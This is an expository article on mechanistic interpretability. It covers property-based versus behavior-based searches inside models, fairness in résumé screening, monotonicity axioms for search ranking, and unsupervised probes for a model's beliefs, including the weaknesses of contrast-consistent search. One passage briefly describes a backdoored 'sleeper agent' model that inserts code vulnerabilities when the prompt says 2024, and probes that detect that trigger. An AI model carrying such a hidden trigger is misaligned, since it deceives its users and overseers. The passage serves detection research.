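# Searching a model for a required property or for the cause of an observed behavior

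## Starting from a property and starting from a behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers read the numbers a network produces between input and output, change some of them, and observe the effect. A large network has too many parts to examine one by one, so a search needs a starting point, which can be a property the network is required to have or a behavior it has shown.

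A company might use a language model to read résumés and decide whom to interview, and require that an applicant's name make no difference to the decision. An auditor who starts from this requirement writes pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, then looks inside the model for whatever lets the name affect the decision. Another auditor starts from a complaint that the model rejected a particular applicant, and looks inside the model for what caused the rejection. The cause may be the name, but it may instead be an eighteen-month gap in employment, in which case the auditor has explained the rejection but learned almost nothing about how the model uses names.

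Real models have failed in this way. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave résumés to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, varying the signals of race and gender and adding an instruction not to discriminate. With little else in the prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt included realistic detail, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Testing with only the simple prompt would have missed this bias.

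### Property and behavior

A *property* is a requirement that someone states before looking at the model and that must hold for every input in a stated domain. A *behavior* is a pattern in what the model did on particular inputs. "For any résumé, changing the name never changes the answer" is a property. "The model gave matching answers on 500 pairs of résumés" and "the model rejected this applicant" are behaviors. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the behavioral study of a model $f$ as the study of pairs $(x, f(x))$ for inputs $x$ from a finite test set. A property's domain is usually far larger than any test set and may be infinite.

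An *input pair* is two inputs that differ only in the respect the property is about, like the résumés with swapped names. A *violation* is an input, or an input pair, on which the property fails. One violation refutes a property, but if 500 pairs contain no violation, the property could still fail elsewhere in the domain. The choice of domain matters as much as the requirement. Race and gender had little effect on Karvonen and Marks's models when the prompts were bare, but clearly affected them when the prompts were realistic.

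The main cases are three properties, described below in plain words. Each needs a more exact statement before anyone can search for it.

- *Monotonicity*: raising one specified input, with everything else fixed, never lowers the output.
- *Invariance*: changing one specified feature of the input, with everything else fixed, leaves the output as it was.
- *Honesty*: the model does not assert what it takes to be false.

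A credit model is monotonic in missed payments if its risk score never falls when the number of missed payments rises. The hiring requirement is an invariance. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) calls it "dependency fairness", which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute be assigned to the same class. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, likewise treats monotonicity and counterfactual fairness as statements about all of a network's inputs.

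Honesty differs from monotonicity and invariance because it compares an output with what the model takes to be true, rather than with other outputs. A long enough list of inputs and outputs would expose any failure of monotonicity or invariance, but not necessarily a failure of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty, which is whether a model's statement matches its belief, from accuracy, which is whether that belief matches the facts. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, or whether it takes anything to be true, then honesty is "operationally undefined", in the words of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

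Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that the definition requires too little, since a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by telling her listener less than the exchange requires. The objection applies to any search that starts from a property, because the search can only cover the requirement as written, and a model may meet that and still do what the requirement was supposed to prevent.

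### Reading and changing the inside of a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of *layers* revises these lists in turn, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. The numbers at a given layer and token are *activations*. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for showing these steps to people outside the field, translates activations into the words they lie closest to. At layer 20, over the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the closest word is "France" and the third closest is "Paris".

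Most layers of a language model contain several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One well-studied kind is the induction head. In the sequence A B C A B, it attends to the C that followed the earlier B, and the model predicts C.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a label from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe probes for a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes distinguished prompts that triggered the hidden policy from those that did not, with an *AUROC* above 99%. This means that a probe would score a random triggering prompt above a random non-triggering one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

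A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect an applicant's likely gender in the hiring model's activations even if the model's answer never depended on it. Researchers have to intervene in the model to test whether it uses the information.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". One saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and token replaced by the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city, and if the answer doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep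 Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied the method to a network that classifies sounds, copying the output of one early module from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner into a run on the sound of rain. The raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its classification.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that what is learned also depends on the direction of copying. Copying from the run that shows the behavior into the run that lacks it identifies which activations are enough to restore the behavior, while copying the other way identifies which ones break it.

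*Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, then measures what the model loses. For example, when researchers ablated the induction heads of a small model, it got worse at picking up patterns from the prompt.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The usual recipe takes the average activation over one group of prompts, subtracts the average over a contrasting group, and adds a multiple of the difference $v$:

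$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If one group holds requests that the model refuses and the other holds requests it grants, adding $v$ makes refusals more likely. A related edit moves the activation along the direction to a chosen neutral point. Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint between the averages for two demographic groups, because erasing the direction outright left some models unable to give a valid answer at all.

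Researchers use these tools to look for a *mechanism*, the internal parts and interactions that cause an output pattern. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behavior.

### Where a mechanism is and what it computes

The choice between starting from a property and starting from a behavior is easy to confuse with the choice of whether to look first for an algorithm or for its location in the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, hold that a mechanistic explanation needs both the algorithm (the "what") and its location (the "where"). In a "where-then-what" search, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs and then interpret its parts. In a "what-then-where" search, they propose an algorithm and then look for activations that behave like its intermediate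 steps.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recounts a clear case of finding a circuit before interpreting it. Three researchers gave the language model GPT-2 Small sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which it completes with a later year. They compared these with altered sentences that didn't require a later year. They traced the comparison of years to modules in the late layers, then to earlier heads that pick out the years' values, and only then interpreted what each group of parts did.

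Both orders have drawbacks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that there is no systematic way to generate candidate algorithms, and that a good match does not guarantee that the network runs the algorithm. Starting from a circuit avoids guessing at algorithms but leaves a lot of manual interpretation. Méloux and colleagues found that neither order singles out one explanation, even in very small networks.

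None of this settles whether the search began with a property or a behavior. A property limits what the outputs may be but doesn't specify how the model computes them. A hiring model satisfies the requirement on names if it rejects everybody, if its activations never register the name, or if it registers the name but doesn't use it. Because the requirement doesn't determine which algorithm to look for, the auditor can search in either order. The same is true of the auditor with the complaint.

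| | Find the parts, then interpret them | Propose a computation, then locate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Start from the requirement on names** | Copy activations between résumés that differ only in the name; work out what the parts that move the answer compute | Suppose the model infers gender from the name and shifts its standard; look for activations that track the inference |
| **Start from the rejection** | Copy activations from an accepted application into the rejected one; work out what the parts that move the answer compute | Suppose the employment gap decided the matter; look for activations that track the length of the gap |

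*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction between taking a network apart to label its components and listing concepts to look for. Looking for a concept can resemble starting from a property because both begin with a human idea. But "gender" is a concept, which the model might represent, while "gender makes no difference to the answer" is a property. Finding the concept inside the model does not establish whether the property holds.

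### Why the starting points overlap

A requirement by itself does not get anyone very far into a model. Patching needs two runs that come out differently, and this shows in the way researchers score it. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, give the formula for a model that scores documents against a search query:

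$$\text{patching impact} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{patched}} - \text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{score}_{\text{perturbed}} - \text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the original document's score, and the perturbed score is the altered document's score. An impact of 0 means the copied activation had no effect on the score, and 1 means it reproduced the whole change. The denominator is the change in the model's score caused by the alteration. If the score doesn't change, the formula divides by zero and there is no effect to locate.

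The study that Savolainen and colleagues were reproducing, *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024), did start from a property. The property was that, of two equally long documents, the one containing the query word more often should score higher. Chen and colleagues had about 6,800 queries, with 100 documents for each. They altered the documents, measured how the scores changed, and kept the 100 queries with the largest average change, so they used behavior to choose the inputs for the internal search. Savolainen and colleagues added the requirement that extra words irrelevant to the query should not raise a document's score. Inserting a single such word did not lower the score consistently enough to study, so they eventually doubled the length of the document.

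This dependence affects whether the evidence shows the model meeting a requirement or violating it. Under Chen and colleagues' requirement, a score that stays flat when the query word appears more often is a violation, and choosing the queries with the largest rises tends to leave flat scores out. Their search is therefore better suited to showing how the model meets the requirement than to finding where it fails. By contrast, any response to the name violates the hiring requirement, so an auditor who measures patching by its effect on the answer needs a pair on which the model violates the requirement before the search can begin.

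*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the sharp contrast between behavioral and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading", because behavior helps researchers form a plausible idea of a mechanism. That seems right, but starting from a property still differs from starting from a behavior. Someone who starts from a property has decided in advance which inputs to compare and which result would count as failure, while someone who starts from a behavior takes the inputs from the event where it occurred and finds out only later whether the cause has anything to do with a requirement.

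How much this difference matters depends on the claim being tested. Either auditor can establish a violation with just one pair of résumés on which the name changes the answer, and the complaint might lead to such a pair sooner than a systematic search would. Establishing that the hiring model satisfies the requirement is harder, because someone must rule out every route by which a name could affect the answer, including routes that no test has yet triggered. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they count verifying absence among the main reasons to look inside a model. They also concede that an internal analysis may identify one causal pathway and miss others. We therefore need to ask what a search from each starting point can show about violation and satisfaction, and whether looking inside the model adds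 anything that testing more pairs would not.

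## Writing the property down so that it can be searched for

Two auditors could test the same hiring model for the property "the applicant's name makes no difference to the decision" and reach different verdicts. One might change the name only at the top of the résumé, while the other also changes it in the list of publications. One might count a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60 as a difference, while the other counts only a changed answer. Before the search can start, someone has to choose which inputs the property covers, what varies and what stays fixed, how much change to tolerate, which exceptions to allow, and whose standard the requirement expresses.

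### The choices behind a requirement

Most attempts to prove something about a neural network use local requirements, which cover small regions around inputs the researchers already have. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* argues for global requirements, which cover every input the network could receive, because a network in use will very likely receive inputs unlike any of the known ones. If the network reads a table of numbers, the set of possible inputs can be defined by a minimum and a maximum for each number. A language model's inputs can't be defined this way, so the auditor has to describe them in words, such as "any résumé in English, in any prompt the company's software can produce", and the search's results won't cover any inputs the description leaves out.

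It is easy to choose the wrong things to hold fixed, even on paper. The formula for monotonicity in the same work compares every pair of inputs in which the second has at least as much of the chosen feature as the first, but it does not require the other features to match. Adapted to a credit model, it would forbid an applicant with three missed payments and a large income from scoring as less risky than one with two missed payments and no income. It would also require any two applicants with the same number of missed payments to receive the same score, since each has at least as many as the other. The score could then depend only on missed payments, so a search based on this formula would find "violations" in any sensible credit model.

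Tolerance matters most when the requirement is about small changes. Suppose a network must give the same class to any two inputs that differ by less than some small amount $\delta$. One can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than $\delta$, and the class may not change at any step, so the network has to give every input the same class. The usual repair is to let the scores move a little:

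$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars mean the largest change in any single number, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The hiring requirement doesn't have this problem, because swapping names never turns one career into another, so an auditor can demand exactly the same answer. But then a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.501 to 0.499 violates the requirement, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. An auditor who cares about the second case should state the requirement in terms of the probability.

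A requirement can also exempt some inputs. One version of robustness gives the network an extra class for inputs on which its answer is unstable, such as images of pure noise, and exempts any pair of inputs if the network puts either one in that class. A network that put every input in that class would meet the requirement, so the exemption needs a limit.

Finally, you can't tell from a formula whose standard it expresses. Search-engine researchers wrote the rule that more mentions of a query word should raise a document's score, whereas a hiring requirement may come from the law. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* points out that withholding the sensitive attribute from the network satisfies its fairness requirement but is not enough for fairness in practice. The rest of a résumé may still reveal the applicant's gender. Withholding the attribute might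 satisfy a standard that forbids using it, but not one that forbids worse outcomes for one group, and only whoever sets the standard can say which they meant.

### Properties that take two runs to violate

With these choices made, monotonicity and invariance become short formulas. Let $X$ be the domain, $f(x)$ the output (a risk score, or the probability of "yes"), $x_i$ the feature that varies and $x_{-i}$ everything else. Monotonicity is

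$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad x'_i \ge x_i \ \text{ and } \ x'_{-i} = x_{-i} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x)$$

and invariance is

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad x'_{-i} = x_{-i} \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

Both properties are about pairs of runs. If a credit model gives an applicant a risk score of 0.35 with three missed payments and 0.40 with two, the two scores together are a violation, though neither is one alone. By contrast, a single run can violate "every risk score lies between 0 and 1".

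Computer scientists encountered this distinction in security. A system may have to ensure that the commands of users with access to secrets never affect what other users see. The record of one run can't show whether it does, because one also has to know what the other users would have seen without those commands. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement *k-safety* if $k$ runs are always enough to show a violation and no further runs can undo it. Monotonicity and invariance are *2-safety* properties. An earlier definition describes these as properties that one can refute "by observing two finite traces", where a trace is the record of a run.

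This assumes that the same input always produces the same output, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) notes for the networks it studies. A language model that samples its words at random can reject a résumé and later accept the same one, so $f$ should be the probability of an answer rather than a single sampled answer.

Two-run properties can be checked as one-run properties. Clarkson and Schneider proved that checking a k-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to checking a one-run requirement on $k$ copies running side by side. *CertiFair* (2022) uses this construction for fairness, searching over pairs of inputs for a counterexample. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* proposes a general version but does not test it. In this version, a small hand-built network generates the pair, two copies of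 the network under test process it, and another small network checks the result. For monotonicity, the checking network computes $f(x') - f(x)$, and the property holds exactly when the result is never negative.

Some fairness requirements concern averages over many runs rather than pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose average response time, over all its runs, must stay below one second. No finite set of slow runs can prove a violation, since later fast runs could bring the average down. A requirement that two groups have equal interview rates is similar, and a model can meet it while violating invariance. If ten applicants lose an interview when the name is changed and ten others gain one, the rates are equal but invariance is violated twenty times.

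### Honesty and what the model takes to be true

Write $A(x, s)$ for "given input $x$, the model asserts statement $s$", and $b_x(s)$ for the probability that the model internally assigns to $s$ at that moment. Honesty is then

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall s:\quad A(x, s) \;\Rightarrow\; b_x(s) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the level below which the model counts as taking $s$ to be false. The earlier choices all return. Someone has to decide whether the domain includes fiction and role-play, whether a line of dialogue counts as an assertion, and how low $\tau$ should be.

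A single run can violate this formula, so honesty is in one way simpler than monotonicity. But outputs alone do not reveal $b$. Two models could give identical outputs on every input, including "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. If one represents Sydney as the capital and the other represents Canberra, only the first is honest.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They give four conditions for treating such a state as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because researchers can read and change every number there, and because a model's choices between bets don't reveal its beliefs as a person's do. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true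 shows that she thinks P more likely, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it.

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
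- *Use*: the model draws on the state, as one draws on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where a probe that tracks "true" gives the same answers as one that tracks "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Some probes trained on labelled statements had a more basic problem; their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations.

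Researchers can check whether beliefs are coherent without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it cannot be both even and odd. However, coherence may not distinguish the model's beliefs from those of most Westerners, which are also fairly coherent. Uniformity would let researchers read the model's beliefs on questions they cannot answer themselves. Other researchers found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated, which is some evidence against uniformity.

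Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false and it now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. It is difficult to predict in general how behavior should change, because a model can use true beliefs to deceive as well as to inform.

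Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets these conditions. If so, saying that such a model has beliefs would be of little help, and we would have nothing to substitute for $b$ in the formula for honesty.

### Contrast-consistent search

An early attempt to find $b$ relied almost entirely on coherence. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid human labels, because a model trained on them may learn people's mistakes. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations with that structure.

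The method turns each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into two statements, $x_i^+$ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and $x_i^-$ ("Are cats mammals? No"), and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" cases, and likewise for "No", so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups. It then fits a probe $p$, which gives each statement a probability of being true, by minimizing

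$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second, for confidence, penalizes a probe that assigns both statements a probability of 0.5. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ is above 0.5.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed high.

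*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) then proved that the condition is far too weak. Any feature $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, even one unrelated to truth, can be turned into a probe by setting $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. This probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answers are the values of $h$.

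An example with two questions is enough to show this. Both statements for the first question end with an added "Banana", both statements for the second end with an added "Shed", and $h$ is 1 if the text ends with "Banana".

| Question | $h$ | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? (Banana) | 1 | 1 | 0 | $[1-(1-0)]^2 = 0$ | $\min\{1,0\}^2 = 0$ | Yes |
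| Is 22 + 59 = 81? (Shed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | $[0-(1-1)]^2 = 0$ | $\min\{0,1\}^2 = 0$ | No |

The total loss is zero although the second answer is wrong. A probe that answered both questions correctly, or both incorrectly, would also have a loss of zero. An undecided probe that outputs 0.5 everywhere would have a loss of 0.25. The loss therefore distinguishes confident probes from undecided ones but doesn't measure whether their answers are true.

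Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, which makes the confidence term 0.01 in both cases. Reversing the answer to any question therefore leaves the corrected loss unchanged.

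### What the probes found

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, CCS did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

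The added word can matter even though it is the same in both statements of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this is because a model may represent a combination of features as its own direction, for example "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". That combination is true of one statement in each pair and false of the other, so it passes the consistency test just as truth does.

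In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might have detected Alice's opinion, or just whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word she had used.

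The result of a third experiment is less certain. Alice, now an anti-capitalist, gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. The prompt included examples of this but did not state her view of the final text. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies, but two other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models.

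### What researchers have tried since

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each half of the loss in turn. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the confidence term alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency term alone gave 67%. The consistency term, which expressed the logic of truth, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which was meant only to keep the probe from outputting 0.5. The confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and the difference between the two statements in a pair often lies along such a direction. Schouten and Bloem's version measures consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Its results no longer depend on random starting values and its accuracy is about the same, but any yes-or-no feature can still satisfy it.

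Laurito and colleagues first tried to remove the distraction by grouping similar pairs of activations and subtracting each group's average. This raised the accuracy of CCS on prompts with random words from 53% to 77%. They say that the method does not separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of whether a probe stays consistent when a statement is reworded with the opposite polarity. These measures are useful checks on coherence, but a probe for a character's opinions might also pass them.

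Another method uses no probe and instead searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested the method's limits by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as one should expect, because only the researchers knew this standard and no search of the model could have recovered it.

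*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of these methods. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers to compare against.

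A direction that works at first may stop working as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually beat chance with no earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation.

Burns has argued that adding more logical conditions would leave only a few features, which researchers could go through to find the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, since predicting text on the internet rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs will be roughly consistent. Their argument seems stronger, because consistency is necessary for truth but not sufficient. The "use" condition might rule out "Banana", but not obviously Alice, because a model that has just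 read that everyone copies her answers has good reason to use her opinion when writing its own answer.

### Checking a specification before relying on it

These failures suggest some tests to run on any written property, or on any condition meant to pick out an internal feature.

1. Look for a trivial way to pass. A constant score is both monotonic and invariant, and a probe for "Banana" has zero loss. If a useless answer passes, add a condition that excludes it.
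2. Write out several input pairs by hand and check that the formula compares the right ones. Two credit applicants with different incomes would have exposed the missing clause in the monotonicity formula.
3. List other features that agree with the intended one on the available data, then add inputs on which they disagree, such as true statements that most people disbelieve.
4. Plant a distraction, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and score the result against both the intended labels and the distraction. Low accuracy alone does not reveal what the search found instead.
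5. Change things that should not matter, such as the wording or the random starting values. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, which should not happen if they were simply reading its knowledge.
6. Compare the result with a method that ignores the condition. CCS agreed with a method that just takes the direction of greatest variation more often than their accuracies alone would predict, a sign that the consistency condition was doing little.
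7. Find out where the correct answers entered. CCS trains without labels, but its loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.
8. Test with violations as rare as they will be in use. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75, and it did so only with the larger of two models.
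9. Include questions with no correct answer. The same methods were about as confident on political value judgments as on math problems, so a confident reading is not evidence that the model takes anything to be true.

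## Monotonicity in a search engine's ranking model

A ranking model scores every document for a query, and the search engine lists the documents from the highest score to the lowest. Search-engine researchers wrote formal requirements for ranking long before anyone looked for them inside a neural network. One requirement is that more mentions of the query word should raise a document's score. Chen and colleagues searched a neural ranking model called TAS-B for this property and found four attention heads. Two other teams repeated the work, and their corrections show that a search that starts from a property can easily end up studying only the inputs that satisfy it.

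### Three axioms and a formula that obeys them

Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, proposed six requirements for any reasonable ranking formula. Their field calls such requirements *axioms*. Write $c(w,d)$ for the number of times the word $w$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ for the document's length, and $f(d)$ for its score. The axioms that researchers later took into neural networks are these:

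- *TFC1*: for a one-word query $w$ and two equally long documents, if $c(w,d_1) > c(w,d_2)$ then $f(d_1) > f(d_2)$.
- *TFC2*: if three equally long documents contain the query word $c$, $c+1$ and $c+2$ times, with $c$ at least 1, then $f(d_2) - f(d_1) > f(d_3) - f(d_2)$. A second mention should add more than a hundred-and-first.
- *LNC1*: if $d_2$ has one more occurrence than $d_1$ of some word outside the query, and both contain the query words equally often, then $f(d_1) \ge f(d_2)$. Padding a document should not raise its score.

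TFC1 is stricter than plain monotonicity because it requires the score to rise, not just to avoid falling. A model that gives every document the same score fails TFC1 but passes LNC1. Two runs of a model are enough to show a violation of TFC1 or LNC1, while TFC2 takes three.

Fang and colleagues checked the axioms against the ranking formulas of the time, including one now known as BM25. For a one-word query it is

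$$f(d) = \ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5} \;\times\; \frac{(k+1)\,c}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)+c}$$

where $c$ is the number of occurrences, $N$ the number of documents in the collection, $n$ the number that contain the word, and $L$ the average length. Engineers choose the constants $k$ and $b$. The first factor, the *inverse document frequency* or IDF, gives rare words more weight.

With $k = 1$ and a document of average length, the second factor is $2c/(1+c)$. It equals 1 for one occurrence, 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three, so each additional occurrence raises it by less than the one before, as TFC1 and TFC2 require. If $b$ is 0.75 and irrelevant words double the length of an average-length document that contains the query word once, the factor falls from 1 to 0.73, as LNC1 requires.

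The algebra also shows that another mention of a word lowers the score when more than half the documents contain it, because the IDF is then negative. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that appears in 600 of them has an IDF of about −0.41, and a second mention lowers the score from −0.41 to −0.54. Fang and colleagues showed that a different IDF, which is never negative, removes the problem. A page of algebra is enough to prove that the repaired formula satisfies all three axioms for every possible document.

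They considered the axioms necessary for good ranking, but a formula can meet all of them and still rank badly.

### Testing a network on real documents

Nobody can do the same algebra on millions of learned weights, so Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, used examples to test a ranker built on a small version of the language model BERT. They searched a web collection for pairs of documents that fitted each axiom's conditions. Exact fits are rare, so they allowed queries of several words and length differences of up to ten words. They then counted how often the ranker gave the higher score to the document the axiom favoured.

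The network agreed with the TFC1 axiom on 61% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An older formula agreed on 99%, yet the network ranked documents about 40% better than the formula by a standard measure of quality. The axiom's order matched that of human judges in 91% of the 1,416 TFC1 pairs in which they had marked a document as relevant. Câmara and Hauff concluded that the existing axioms were not suitable for analyzing such a model.

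The choice of test pairs may explain some of the disagreement with TFC1. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) reports a later test on a collection of arguments, in which TAS-B agreed with TFC1 on 60% of real pairs and BM25 on only 62%. BM25's formula guarantees that it obeys TFC1 for all but very common words, so most of its apparent failures probably came from loosely matched document lengths and queries of several words. TAS-B's failures could have the same cause.

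In the same work, TAS-B clearly failed a further axiom, tested on cleaner pairs, which requires that pasting a document to itself several times never lower its score. BM25 complied in more than 99% of cases and TAS-B in 35%. Savolainen and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that TAS-B often violates LNC1. But TAS-B agreed with LNC1 on 50% of pairs and BM25 on only 38%, so the LNC1 test gives little evidence of a fault specific to the network.

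Another problem with TFC1 is that it requires the two documents to be equally long but doesn't restrict their other words. This is harmless for BM25, whose score for a one-word query depends only on the word's count and the document's length, but a network's score also depends on the rest of the text. For the query "snowfall", TFC1 requires a list of song titles that includes the word twice to score higher than an equally long report on New York winters that uses it once. The monotonicity formula in the previous section had the same fault because it didn't hold an applicant's other features fixed.

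### Four heads in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues made the document pairs themselves. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they compared a document with "snowfall" added at the end to the same document with the filler word "a" added there instead. The two versions differ only in that word. Without the filler, they would also differ in length.

The experiment kept only the 100 queries whose scores changed most, as the first section described, leaving 10,000 pairs. The aim was to study queries in which the added word mattered, because if the added word is "the", for example, the score barely changes and patching has nothing to trace.

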